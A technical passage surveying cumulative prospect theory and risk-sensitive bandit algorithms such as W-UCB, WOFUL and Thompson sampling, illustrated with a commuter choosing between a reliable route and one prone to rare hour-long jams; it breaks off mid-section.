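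Under CPT, only the extreme outcomes gain weight. The top prize of 180 has a weight of w⁺(0.05), or 13%, and the loss of 10 has w⁻(0.05), or 11%. The prize of 100 has a weight of w⁺(0.45) − w⁺(0.40), or only 2.5%. The lottery's value is now about 40, while a sure payment of 85 has a value of 50, so the person takes the sure payment.

Dominance holds in general because moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one never lowers the chance of exceeding any given gain and never raises the chance of exceeding any given loss. The formula applies w⁺ and w⁻ to these chances, and both functions are increasing, so the score cannot fall.

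As Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge, this repair leaves the theory unable to explain why people sometimes choose a dominated option when the wording of the problem hides the dominance. Being unable to reproduce that mistake seems acceptable for an agent that chooses on someone's behalf.

### The two routes

Take punctual arrival as the reference point. Route A is then a certain loss of 4 minutes:

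C(A) = −2.25 × 4^0.88 ≈ −7.6.

Route B has no loss on 95% of mornings and a loss of 60 minutes on the other 5%:

C(B) = −w⁻(0.05) × 2.25 × 60^0.88 ≈ −0.111 × 82.6 ≈ −9.2.

CPT therefore ranks A above B, even though B has the lower average delay. B's score equals that of a guaranteed delay of about 5 minutes, while its average delay is 3 minutes.

Loss aversion does not affect this result, because both routes involve only losses. The shape of the value function favours B. If the commuter applied it without distorting the probability, B would score −4.1 and she would choose it. Overweighting the rare jam reverses the ranking in favour of A, but only if she gives the 5% chance a weight above 9.2%. Prelec's function does this when η is below about 0.79.

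As with the inverted-S distortion measure, she will gamble when a long delay is likely. A 95% chance of being 60 minutes late scores −70, better than the −79 for a guaranteed delay of 57 minutes.

The reference point can also change the choice. Suppose route A is always 10 minutes late instead of 4. For a commuter who expects to be punctual, A scores −17.1 and B still scores −9.2, so she takes B. Her neighbour faces the same delays and has the same parameters, but he has driven A for years and regards 10 minutes late as normal. For him, A scores 0. Route B offers a 95% chance of gaining 10 minutes, worth 6.0 after weighting, and a 5% chance of losing 50 minutes, worth −7.8. B therefore scores −1.8, and he stays with A.

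CPT can also produce the Allais pattern, depending on its parameters. The 1992 median parameters do not produce it for the four traffic policies that Prashanth and colleagues used to motivate the theory. With a reference point of zero throughput, policy 1 scores 437 and policy 2 scores 939, although people supposedly choose policy 1. Policy 2 scores higher because its 10% chance of a throughput of 10,000 gets a weight of 19%. The medians do reproduce the pattern if the highest throughput is 1,400 instead of 10,000. The Allais pattern is therefore better evidence for CPT's general form than for the 1992 medians.

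### Evidence from choice experiments

The 1992 medians come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions for a flat payment of $25. A computer displayed a gamble next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer set of sure amounts then narrowed down the point at which the student switched, known as the cash equivalent. The main analysis used 28 gambles over gains and 28 over losses. Four of the results show the overall pattern, with the last column giving the prediction from the median parameters:

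| Gamble | Average | Median cash equivalent | CPT prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 |

People took risks for unlikely gains and likely losses, and avoided risk for likely gains and unlikely losses. Tversky and Kahneman found this fourfold pattern in 22 of the 25 students. The third row corresponds to the commuter's problem. The students would typically accept a sure loss of $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, just as the formula equates route B with a sure delay of 5 minutes out of a possible 60.

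Another part of the experiment tested the effect of the reference point. Students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger prize. The larger prize had to be $112 for the two gambles to be equally attractive, so an extra $30 of possible loss required $62 of extra gain. The experimenters then added $70 to every fixed amount, which turned all the losses into gains. This time, a $30 reduction in the smaller prize required only $29 of extra gain. A person whose score satisfied translation invariance would have asked for the same $62 in both versions, so none of the coherent risk measures can explain the difference.

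In a separate test of the Allais pattern, 156 money managers chose between options whose hypothetical payments depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, 68% preferred a sure $25,000 to a gamble that paid $25,000 if the index moved by less than 30 points and otherwise paid either $75,000 or nothing. In the second problem, both options paid nothing if the index moved by less than 30 points, and 77% preferred the gamble. The 53% of managers who made both choices violated the independence condition of expected utility.

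This design also tests the idea that the Allais pattern results from regret. Both options paid the same amount when the index moved by less than 30 points, so nobody could regret their choice in that case, whether the amount was $25,000 or nothing. Tversky and Kahneman point out that regret theory therefore predicts that changing the shared amount will not affect people's choices. The same reasoning seems to apply to a utility that depends on what the other option would have paid in the same circumstances.

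Since the students' pay didn't depend on their answers, they may not have thought hard about them. Tversky and Kahneman respond by citing an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata at Beijing University, in which students in the high-stakes condition earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. These students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. The study asked for selling prices, which tend to be higher than cash equivalents derived from choices, so this multiple isn't comparable with the 1992 results. But the result makes carelessness an unlikely explanation for the overweighting of small chances of winning.

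Ruggeri et al. (2020) ran the largest direct test of the original theory. They gave 17 of the 20 choice problems from the 1979 paper, with updated currencies, to 4,098 people in 19 countries. Of the 16 problems with a clear majority in 1979, 15 produced a significant majority for the same option in the pooled data. The 1979 argument rested on 13 comparisons between pairs of problems, and 12 of these also replicated. The effects were mostly weaker, with 77% of the measurements in individual countries smaller than the originals. The reflection effect, the tendency for people to switch from avoiding risk to seeking it when gains become losses, was the least reliable.

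Ruggeri's team also reported that prospect theory could account for 91% of the paired choices and expected utility for 44%. This gap exaggerates the difference between the theories. Two binary choices have four possible patterns, and the team appears to have counted one as inconsistent with prospect theory and two as inconsistent with expected utility. People choosing at random would therefore fit prospect theory about 75% of the time and expected utility about 50%. The share of paired choices showing the one pattern that fits only prospect theory is more informative. It was 47%, compared with 25% expected by chance.

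The replication supports the qualitative patterns that prospect theory was developed to explain, but it didn't estimate CPT's formula or parameters. Evidence that people weight cumulative probabilities instead of separate ones is weaker. Fennema and Wakker reanalysed an experiment in which 42 students chose which of 21 lottery tickets to improve. They concluded that the answers fit cumulative weights better, whatever weighting function the older theory used. *Composition rules in original and cumulative prospect theory* fitted both versions to gambles with two outcomes and then used them to predict cash equivalents for gambles with three. Both predicted very well, with the cumulative theory's predictions slightly too low and the original theory's slightly too high. Since CPT is at most slightly better at predicting people's choices, the main reason to prefer it for a learning agent is that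 it respects dominance and can handle any distribution of returns.

### How strong is loss aversion?

Much of the work on CPT in reinforcement learning uses the 1992 medians directly. Prashanth and colleagues applied them to simulated drivers. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) uses 2.25 and 0.88 in its running example, and *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) lists all four medians as typical human values. These medians come from 25 students choosing between sums of money, so they may not apply to other people or other kinds of choices.

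Researchers have studied loss aversion the most. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles published or circulated between 1992 and 2017. The estimated mean is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. This is a little below the 1992 figure and well above 1, the value at which gains and losses count equally.

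The estimates vary widely around that mean. In the working-paper version, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) reported that 94% of the raw estimates exceed 1. The median is only 1.69, lower than the mean because a few very high values pull the mean up. They also describe two earlier meta-analyses with lower results. One, on consumers' choices of brands, gave a basic estimate of 1.49. The other re-estimated λ from the original data of 17 articles on gambles and got 1.31.

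Differences of this size can change a decision. The neighbour who is used to being 10 minutes late stays with route A only if his λ is above about 1.73. He would stay at the meta-analytic mean of 1.955 but switch to route B at the raw median of 1.69 or at either of the earlier estimates. An engineer could therefore use an estimate from this literature to justify recommending either route.

A mean may also describe individuals poorly. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) measured loss aversion in three representative surveys of the US population, with 3,000 participants in total and real money at stake. About half were loss tolerant, meaning they would accept some gambles that lose money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students in laboratories, had found that 70% to 90% of participants were loss averse. Chapman and colleagues found loss aversion more often in people with high cognitive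 ability, which may explain part of the difference. If so, a system for the general public that uses the 1992 value of λ will be too cautious for many of its users.

The meaning of λ also depends on the rest of the model. Brown and colleagues note that if gains and losses have different exponents, λ depends on the scale of the data. An estimate would then change if an analyst recorded delays in hours instead of minutes. The 1992 medians avoid this problem because both exponents are 0.88, but a model fitted to one person may not. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) compares several definitions of loss aversion. Some concern the slope of the value function near the reference point, and others compare gains and losses of every size. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of loss aversion for the same behavior.

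### Differences between people and situations

The same person's answers also vary between sessions. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated six gambles in a later session, the correlation between a student's two cash equivalents averaged only 0.55. Caution about one type of gamble also poorly predicted caution about others. For example, students who were especially cautious about likely gains were not noticeably more cautious about unlikely losses. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion. How someone invests her savings therefore may not predict how she feels about traffic jams.

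*Absolute and relative stability of loss aversion across contexts* (Spektor, Kellen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which loss aversion disappeared or reversed when the context of the choice changed. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the weights also depend on the description of the gamble, the number of outcomes and the spacing between them. They left these effects out because a more flexible theory would be more complicated and would predict less.

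The reference point is even harder to determine because no one observes it directly. Tversky and Kahneman treat it as the result of an earlier stage of thinking, called framing, for which they had no formal theory. Vaidanis and Kountouris list several candidates, including the status quo, the outcome a person expects and the level that would satisfy her. Most studies assume a reference point. About three-quarters of the estimates in Brown and colleagues' data set it at zero. Zero is a natural choice for a gamble that pays money, but less so for a journey, because the traveller may expect some delay.

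The designer of an agent chooses the reference point. Prashanth and colleagues used the delay on each path under traffic lights with fixed timings, so any shorter delay counted as a gain. This is sensible for drivers who remember the old lights, but after a year of shorter delays they may come to regard the new delays as normal and a return to the old ones as a loss. A fixed reference point would not reflect this change. If the reference point instead followed recent delays, the agent's own actions would change the objective it is optimising.

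### Described and experienced risks

In the experiments so far, researchers told people the odds. Most commuters learn about a route by driving it and never see a figure such as "5% chance of a 60-minute delay". In *What Drives Loss Aversion Across Learning Contexts in Risky Choice?*, Busch and Pachur distinguish between "decisions from description", in which people know the possible payoffs and their probabilities, and "decisions from experience", in which they learn them by sampling.

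The distinction matters most for rare events. People who read about a small probability tend to give it too much weight, as in the 1992 experiment, while people who learn the odds from experience tend to choose as though they gave it too little. They do so partly because a small sample often doesn't include the rare event. Ten mornings on route B, for example, will more often than not pass without a delay. Memory may add to the effect if people give recent trips more weight than older ones, since the most recent trips will usually have been on time.

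Loss aversion seems to depend less on how people learn. Busch (2024) combined existing datasets that allow a direct comparison and found that losses generally counted for more than gains in both settings. The difference between the settings was small, and there wasn't enough data to show that it was real. If this holds up, a designer could use the same value function for both kinds of user and change only the probability weighting.

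That change would reverse the recommendation for the two original routes. A visitor who reads that route B has a 5% chance of an hour's delay might give the delay a weight of 11% and choose A. A resident who has driven B for months might give the same delay a weight of 5% or less, so that B scores −4.1 or better and she chooses it. An agent that applies the 1992 weights to both drivers will recommend A to both, which matches the visitor's choice but is wrong for the resident, at least when judged by what she would choose herself.

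This complicates the design of learning agents, because many of them serve the same people every day. A navigation app also changes what its users know. If it displays the odds, residents can compare them with their own experience, and their choices may shift towards the visitor's. If it always sends them along A, they never get the experience that would have made them comfortable with B. So the designer can't choose the weighting function once from published experiments alone, but must also consider what users have experienced and what the agent will show them.

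## Learning from samples which arm people would prefer

Computing a score such as CPT's requires the probability of each outcome, but a learning agent has only a list of past outcomes for each arm. The mean of that list converges to the arm's average reward, which is the wrong number if the score distorts probabilities. With w(p) = √p, an arm that pays 1 with a probability of 1% has an average of 0.01 and a score of 0.1, and the ratio of score to average grows without limit as the prize gets rarer. Gopalan and colleagues describe the difficulty as a mismatch between the true distribution, which generates the samples, and the distorted distribution, which determines the score. The agent therefore has to estimate the whole distribution and apply the distortion to that estimate.

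### Sorting and weighting the samples

Prashanth and colleagues proposed an estimator that does this, originally for scoring policies in an MDP. The agent sorts its n samples from worst to best, x₍₁₎ to x₍ₙ₎, and converts each into a subjective gain or loss. It then weights each one by a difference between two values of w. Jagannathan and Prashanth (2022), in *Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the part for gains as

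Σ u⁺(x₍ᵢ₎) · [w⁺((n + 1 − i)/n) − w⁺((n − i)/n)],

and the part for losses, which the agent subtracts, is

Σ u⁻(x₍ᵢ₎) · [w⁻(i/n) − w⁻((i − 1)/n)].

This is the CPT formula for a finite list of outcomes, with a probability of 1/n for each sample. In the 2015 version, the weights for gains were off by one position, so a single win in ten trials received zero weight. The effect of this error shrinks as n grows.

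An ordinary mean of ten samples gives each a weight of 10%. If all ten are losses, the 1992 median parameters give the worst sample a weight of 17.0%, the second worst 8.7% and the third worst 7.1%. Suppose the commuter drives route B on ten mornings. An hour's delay has a value of −82.6 to her, so if she meets one jam, the estimate for the route is 17.0% of that, or about −14. If she meets no jams, the estimate is 0.

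| Jams in ten trips | Chance | Estimated score of B | Better route by this estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | B |
| 1 | 32% | −14.1 | A |
| 2 | 7% | −21.2 | A |
| 3 or more | 1% | −27.1 or worse | A |

The true score of B is −9.2 and that of A is −7.6, so A is better, but after ten trips B will more often than not look better. No number of jams in ten trips gives an estimate near −9.2. The estimator is also biased. Its average over all possible sets of ten trips is −6.3, whereas a sample mean is unbiased at any sample size. The bias disappears as the number of trips grows, but slowly enough to matter for rare events. After 100 trips, there is still a 26% chance of having seen three or fewer jams, in which case B will look better than A.

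### How many samples are enough

The error bound for this estimator combines the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality with a condition on w. The inequality concerns the empirical distribution, which gives each of n independent samples a probability of 1/n. For any true distribution, the probability that the empirical and true cumulative distribution functions differ by more than t at some point is at most 2 exp(−2nt²).

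The condition is Hölder continuity, which limits how much w can magnify an error in a probability:

|w(p) − w(q)| ≤ L · |p − q|^α for all p and q,

with a constant L and an exponent α between 0 and 1. When α is 1, w is called Lipschitz and its slope never exceeds L. If the subjective values lie between 0 and M, an error of t in the probabilities changes the score by at most L · M · t^α. Combining the two facts gives the bound that Gopalan and colleagues use:

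P(|estimate − true score| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2n · (ε/(LM))^(2/α)).

Keeping the error to at most ε therefore takes on the order of ε^(−2/α) samples, or ε^(−2) if w is Lipschitz. Tversky and Kahneman's function isn't Lipschitz, because it is infinitely steep at 0 and 1. Near zero it behaves like p^η, so its exponent α equals η, which is 0.61 for gains. Ignoring constants, the bound at ε = 0.1 is about 1,900 samples, compared with 100 for a Lipschitz w. Halving the error multiplies the bound by almost 10 instead of 4. Prelec's function rises from zero faster than any power of p, so no α satisfies the condition and the bound does not apply.

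These figures describe the worst case over all functions with the same exponent, and the commuter's problem is much easier. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, 1,000 trips on route B are enough to estimate every cumulative probability to within 3.9 percentage points, with 90% confidence. Hölder continuity then guarantees the weight on the jam only to within 15 points, which is more than the weight itself. The typical error is about 1 point, because the observed frequency of a rare event varies little from sample to sample, which largely makes up for the steepness of w near zero. When η is above one half, as both 1992 medians are, a direct calculation for bounded outcomes shows that the typical error shrinks like 1/√n, as it does for an average. Realistic weighting therefore weakens the available guarantee but does not necessarily make the estimate less accurate.

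The restriction to bounded outcomes matters because without it the score can be infinite even when the average is finite. Prashanth and colleagues give an example in which the chance of an outcome above z is 1/z² for every z ≥ 1. The average is 2, but with w(p) = p^(1/3) the score is infinite. Jagannathan and Prashanth handle unbounded outcomes by assuming sub-Gaussian tails, meaning extreme outcomes become rare at least as fast as under a normal distribution. Their estimator also ignores everything beyond a cut-off that rises slowly with the number of samples.

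### W-UCB

The agent needs more than estimates to decide which arm to try next. If the commuter met a jam on her first trip along B and then always took the route with the better estimate, she would never drive B again. The UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm avoids this through optimism. It adds a bonus to each arm's estimate, larger for arms it has tried less, and plays the arm with the highest total. It may try a bad arm again, but each trial shrinks that arm's bonus.

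Gopalan and colleagues adapted the method to distorted probabilities and called it W-UCB. They wrote it for costs. For rewards, the agent first tries each arm once. In round m it then computes an index for every arm,

estimated score + LM · (3 log m / (2l))^(α/2),

where l is the number of times it has played that arm. It plays the arm with the highest index, adds the new outcome to that arm's list and sorts the list again. The size of the bonus comes straight from the error bound, so the true score exceeds the index with a probability of at most 2/m³.

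Suppose it is the commuter's 101st morning, and she has driven A 60 times and B 40 times, with two jams on B. The estimates are −7.6 for A and −9.2 for B. For her weighting of losses, α is 0.69 and L is about 1.45, and M, the value of an hour's delay, is 82.6. The bonuses are then 56.8 for A and 65.4 for B, so the indices are 49 and 56, and she drives B. The bonuses are so much larger than the difference between the estimates that the algorithm still does little more than alternate between the routes.

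Regret in this setting is the gap Δ between an arm's score and the best arm's score, added up over the rounds. (The comparison is with the best single arm, although for some scores a mixture of arms does better.) After the opening round, W-UCB can play a worse arm for only three reasons. The best arm's index may have fallen below its true score, the worse arm's estimate may be far too high, or the worse arm's bonus may still exceed half the gap. The first two happen so rarely that they add only a constant to the regret. The third stops once the agent has played the arm often enough, which takes a number of trials proportional to log n / Δ^(2/α). Each of these trials costs Δ, so the expected regret after n rounds is at most

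Σ 3(2LM)^(2/α) · log n / (2Δ^(2/α − 1)) + a constant,

where the sum runs over the worse arms. With α = 1 this is the usual log n / Δ. With α = 0.61 the power of Δ is about 2.3, so halving the gap multiplies the bound by almost 5 instead of 2. A version that does not depend on the gaps grows like n^0.70 instead of √n, up to logarithms, which still means that regret per round goes to zero.

The guarantee is useless for a single commuter, because with her numbers it allows more than 50 million mornings on B before it rules out further mistakes. The same formula applied to average delays would allow a few hundred thousand, so the distortion makes an already loose bound much looser. A navigation app could collect enough data by pooling its users' trips, but only if the users all had the same attitude to delay.

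Gopalan and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form, in both n and Δ. For any algorithm that plays bad arms rarely on every problem, there is a weighting function with the given L and α, and a set of arms, for which the regret is at least

Σ (LM)^(2/α) · log n / (4Δ^(2/α − 1))

in the long run. They conclude that W-UCB is essentially unimprovable over the class of Hölder-continuous weights. The proof, however, uses a function that is infinitely steep at p = 1/2, where observed frequencies are noisiest. The weighting functions fitted to people are flat in the middle and steep at the ends, where frequencies are most stable. The theorem therefore leaves room for an algorithm that does better on human weights in particular.

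### Why ordinary UCB can keep choosing the wrong arm

Ordinary UCB looks for the arm with the best average, so it would settle on route B. The commuter would then lose 1.6 units of CPT value almost every morning, and her regret would grow in proportion to time. Gopalan and colleagues note that UCB-V has the same fault. This version of UCB uses each arm's variance only to set the size of the bonus, and still looks for the best average.

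The experiments tested both algorithms on two simulated problems, with η = 0.61 and 100 repetitions. In one, the agent chose between a 10% chance of losing $50 and a sure loss of $7. The gamble's average loss is $5, but its distorted loss is about $9.3 by the paper's formula (the paper prints $10.55). In the other, the agent chose between a 1% chance of losing $500 and a 3% chance of losing $250. The average losses are $5 and $7.50, while the distorted ones are about $27.6 and $25.2. UCB's regret grew linearly in both problems, and W-UCB's was much lower. The problems were chosen so that average and distorted losses would rank the options differently, so the results confirm the theory but don't show how often such disagreements occur in practice.

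### Too many routes to try each one

Trying every arm is impossible on a large road network. A grid of ten by ten blocks has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners but only 220 stretches of road, so a linear bandit learns about the stretches. Each route is a list x of zeros and ones showing which of the d stretches it uses, and its delay is the sum of the delays on those stretches. In the model of Gopalan and colleagues, the delay on each stretch is an unknown mean plus standard normal noise, so the delays of longer routes are noisier.

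Their algorithm, WOFUL, modifies an existing method for averages called OFUL. Every round has four steps:

1. Estimate the mean delay of every stretch by regression on the trips so far.
2. Draw a confidence region around the estimate, containing all the sets of mean delays that remain plausible.
3. For each route, take the plausible means that make it look best, and compute the distorted delay they imply.
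4. Drive the route with the lowest distorted delay and record the result.

OFUL differs from WOFUL only in the third step, where it uses the average delay. WOFUL's regret is of order d√n up to logarithmic factors, the same as OFUL's, and this bound holds for weighting functions that are not Hölder continuous.

Distortion makes learning much harder with separate arms but not here, because WOFUL takes the shape of the noise as given and has to learn only the means. If every outcome of an option shifts by *a* minutes, its distorted score changes by at most 2|*a*|, however steep *w* is, so a small error in the mean causes only a small error in the score. With W-UCB, the agent must learn the probability of the rare jam itself, and *w* can magnify errors in that probability. WOFUL's assumption about the noise is doubtful for a commuter, because normal noise cannot describe a road that is clear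 on 95% of mornings and blocked for an hour on the rest.

The experiment used a traffic simulator, Green Light District, with a three-by-three grid and a network of 11 junctions. After learning, the two algorithms settled on these routes:

| Network | Algorithm | Average delay | Distorted delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 grid | OFUL | 51.71 | −2.9 |
| 3×3 grid | WOFUL | 57.86 | −6.75 |
| 11 junctions | OFUL | 56.09 | −9.74 |
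| 11 junctions | WOFUL | 58.54 | −22.21 |

Lower is better in both columns. WOFUL's detour was on average 12% slower on the grid and 4% slower on the larger network. Gopalan and colleagues suggest that the longer route was more variable, and that the weighting function exaggerated the small chance of a quick trip. If so, the algorithm chose a slower and less predictable route, the opposite of what the commuter wants when she prefers A to B. The distorted delays are also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't explain why they are negative when its definition for separate arms gives a positive score to any route whose delays are all positive. The experiment shows that a different score can lead to a different route, but no traveller judged whether the new route was better.

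*Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits* (Dey, Bhore and Ghosh, 2026) extends the idea to continuous choices, such as what time to leave home, where the average reward may be almost any smooth function of the choice. The algorithm keeps a set of functions that fit the data and picks the action with the best distorted score under any of them. Regret again grows at the same rate as for averages. The argument uses the same limit of 2|a|, so it holds for every increasing w, including Prelec's function. Finding the best action can be computationally hard for general classes of functions.

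Dey and colleagues also remove the assumption that the agent knows the noise distribution, a problem that earlier work on linear bandits had left open. The agent keeps every combination of reward function and noise distribution that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. This extension requires the noise density to be at least some minimum, p_min, throughout its range, and one term of the regret bound is proportional to 1/p_min. A rare jam means that the density is low somewhere, which makes p_min small, so the bound is weakest for the problems that motivate the distortion.

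The motivating example shows that the preferred policy can depend on the parameters. One health policy is certain to save 200 lives, and another has a 35% chance of saving 600. With a weighting parameter of 0.5, the risky policy scores 182, so the safe one is preferred. With the 1992 median of 0.61, it scores 207 and is preferred instead. The example does not distort values, but adding the curved value function for gains would restore the safe choice.

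### CVaR, mean-variance and Thompson sampling

The loop behind W-UCB works for any risk measure that the agent can estimate with a known margin of error. In Jagannathan and Prashanth's template, the agent estimates the measure from the samples, adjusts the estimate optimistically to allow for error, and plays the arm that looks best. Only the estimate and the size of the adjustment change from one measure to another. For CVaR at the worst 10%, the estimate is the average of the worst tenth of the samples. After ten trips on B, this is 60 minutes if there was exactly one jam and 0 if there was none, while the true value is 30. CVaR is therefore just as vulnerable to a rare event in a small sample. For mean-variance, the agent uses the sample mean and variance.

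Both measures nevertheless have better guarantees than CPT, with errors that shrink like 1/√n and regret that grows like log n / Δ. Tan and colleagues explain the result for CVaR through the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into another. A change of one minute in this distance changes CVaR by at most 1/α minutes, where α is now the tail share. For the worst 10%, this factor is 10, so the bound requires about 100 times as many samples as for an average, though the rate is the same. Distortion with w(p) = √p has no such limit, because an event of probability p that adds one minute of delay changes the distribution in proportion to p but the score by √p, and the ratio 1/√p grows without bound as p shrinks.

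Thompson sampling explores without a bonus. In each round, the agent randomly draws one distribution for each arm from those that are plausible given the data. It scores these distributions and plays the arm whose distribution scores best. The draws for an arm with few samples vary widely, so that arm sometimes scores best by chance and the agent explores it.

Jagannathan and Prashanth describe a 2021 version for CVaR by Baudry and three co-authors. For each arm, the agent stores every outcome plus an imaginary one equal to the best possible. Each round, it draws random weights for these outcomes, uniformly from all sets of weights that add up to 1, and computes the CVaR of the reweighted list. Suppose the commuter meets a jam on her first trip along B, so her list for B contains 60 minutes and an imaginary 0. B will look better than A only if the jam's random weight is below 0.67%, so she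 will try B again about once in 150 mornings, whereas without the imaginary outcome she would never try it again.

For outcomes within known limits, this method's regret matches the best possible to leading order, including the constant that multiplies log n. That constant is the arm's gap Δ divided by the smallest statistical distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the arm's distribution and one that would score better than the best arm. Zhu and Tan's 2020 version for mean-variance needs less storage. It draws a plausible mean and a plausible variance for each arm, and assumes normally distributed outcomes, which route B's are not.

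Until this year, each of these methods needed its own proof. Chang (2026), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards*, proved that random reweighting of past outcomes achieves the best possible constant for any continuous risk measure. A risk measure is continuous if a small enough change in the cumulative probabilities changes the score only a little. This condition is weaker than Lipschitz continuity, and it covers mean-variance, CVaR, entropic risk and distortion measures with a continuous distortion function. The result answers a question that Chang and Tan had left open in 2022. The proof was difficult because every new sample adds another random weight, which made the old bounds grow faster than exponentially. Chang groups the outcomes into a fixed number of bins, so the number of weights that matter stays constant. For sub-Gaussian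 outcomes, which have no known maximum, the algorithm drops the imaginary best outcome.

The theorem requires each arm's distribution to have a bounded density, so no single outcome can have positive probability. Routes A and B violate this as we have described them, but real travel times presumably don't, because they vary by seconds. The theorem also holds only in the limit of very many rounds, so it doesn't bound the regret over the first few hundred mornings.

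| Method | Score | Main condition | Regret from a worse arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | average | sub-Gaussian outcomes | log n / Δ |
| UCB template with a risk estimate | CVaR, mean-variance | sub-Gaussian outcomes | log n / Δ |
| W-UCB | distorted probabilities, CPT | bounded outcomes, Hölder w | log n / Δ^(2/α − 1) |
| Thompson sampling, Baudry and co-authors | CVaR | bounded outcomes | best possible constant |
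| Thompson sampling, Chang | any continuous measure | bounded density, sub-Gaussian outcomes | best possible constant |

If the agent can practise in a simulator, bad trials do no harm and only the final recommendation matters. Jagannathan and Prashanth discuss Successive Rejects for this case. It divides a fixed number of trials into phases and discards the arm that looks worst at the end of each one, so the remaining trials go to the arms that are hardest to tell apart.

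### Learning from old records

Sometimes the agent can't experiment and has only records of earlier decisions. Wan and colleagues study this offline problem for contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some information, such as the weather, before it chooses. The records include outcomes only for the road each driver took. To estimate how a new policy would perform, the method keeps the trips on which the old and new policies agree and weights each by one over the probability that the old policy would make that choice. If the old policy sent one driver in five along B in the rain, each such trip counts five times in the estimated distribution of outcomes.

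Optimism is a mistake offline because an agent with fixed records never discovers that it has overrated an untried option, whereas an agent that is still learning soon does. The method therefore chooses the policy with the highest lower confidence bound. Where the records contain no information about a choice, it can assume the worst outcome. The shortfall against the best policy then shrinks like 1/√n, the same rate as for averages. This requires only that the policy that produced the records had a reasonable chance of making the choices that the best policy makes. It may have ignored all other options.

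This equality with the average holds for Lipschitz measures, including CVaR and mean-variance when rewards are bounded. Wan and colleagues also list cumulative prospect weighting as an example, but their condition on w excludes Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weighting function.

### Several people competing for the same options

The bandits so far have had one user, so nobody competes for the options. Kunisetty and Ghosh (2026), in *Matching Markets meet Cumulative Prospect Theory*, study N people competing for K options that can each serve one person at a time, as when businesses compete to hire freelancers. Each option has a known ranking of the people and accepts the highest-ranked one who applies. The people learn their own preferences by trying the options. The aim is a stable matching, in which no person and option would both prefer each other to their current partners. Probability weighting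 can change which matching is stable, because someone who overweights small chances may prefer a freelancer who is occasionally brilliant to one who is reliably adequate.

Their first algorithm has the people take turns with the options and scores the options with the sort-and-weight estimator. Once everyone's ranking is clear, the standard Gale–Shapley procedure produces the matching. The regret after T rounds is of order K log T / Δ^(2/α), where Δ is now the smallest gap between options near the top of anyone's ranking. Kunisetty and Ghosh also derive a lower bound, in which the power of 1/Δ is only 2/α − 1. With α = 0.61 and Δ = 0.1, the two powers of 1/Δ are about 1,900 and 190. The algorithm's regret exceeds the lower bound because people keep trying clearly bad options while they work out which of two good ones they prefer. An improved algorithm drops bad options early and matches the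 lower bound when there are many more options than people.

The same steepness of w makes false data more harmful. Kunisetty and Ghosh let an adversary alter the observed rewards by a total amount C, as fake reviews might. If the agents know C, they can widen their margins of error to allow for it, which adds a term of order K(C/Δ)^(1/α) to the regret. With α = 0.61, doubling the corruption multiplies this term by about 3.1, whereas with undistorted probabilities the term would double. If the agents don't know C, the bound is larger, and C also multiplies the main term.

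## When spreading choices over arms beats any single arm

Regret for W-UCB and the other algorithms above is relative to the best single arm. If only the average matters, an agent that knows every distribution can do no better than always choosing that arm. With other scores, spreading choices over several arms sometimes does better, depending on whether the score applies to each choice separately or to the run as a whole.

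### Scoring each choice or the whole run

Suppose one road always makes the commuter 4 minutes late and another always makes her 24 minutes late. She hates unpredictability, so she scores roads by the variance of their delays. Each road has a variance of 0, but if she alternates between them, her delays over the year have a variance of 100, or a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Scoring each morning's road separately and averaging the scores still gives 0, because it leaves out the difference between the roads.

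Write Fᵢ for the distribution of arm i, pᵢ for the share of rounds in which the agent plays it, and U for the score. The two objectives are

per-arm score = Σ pᵢ · U(Fᵢ),

whole-run score = U(Σ pᵢ · Fᵢ).

The mixture inside the second formula is the distribution of a single reward picked at random from the run. The average is linear, so it gives the same number either way. CVaR doesn't. If the commuter splits her mornings evenly between routes A and B, the CVaR for the worst 10% is 17 minutes by the first formula and 18 by the second. (Neither formula scores the total delay over the year, which has a distribution of its own.)

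The objective a person cares about seems to depend on what she knows when she faces the risk. The per-arm score suits a commuter who checks the app before leaving, because she knows which road she will take and can plan around it, so a guaranteed delay of 24 minutes may not bother her. Her employer sees only the arrival times, which the whole-run score describes better. The whole-run score also suits a commuter whose app picks a road at random without telling her, because she faces the mixture of roads each morning.

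*A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria* (Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi, 2018) motivates whole-run scores with drug trials, where doctors test several drugs, one patient after another, on people with similar characteristics. The drug with the best average result may also kill a non-negligible share of patients, and applying CVaR to all the results is one way to limit that. This score reflects the view of whoever runs the trial, whereas a patient who knows which drug she is taking would presumably care about that drug's risks and not about the results across all drugs.

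### When one arm is nearly optimal

The framework of Cassel and colleagues covers any score that depends only on the empirical distribution of the rewards received. This includes every fixed criterion that ignores the order of the rewards, but excludes the preferences of a commuter who minds three bad mornings in a row more than three scattered ones.

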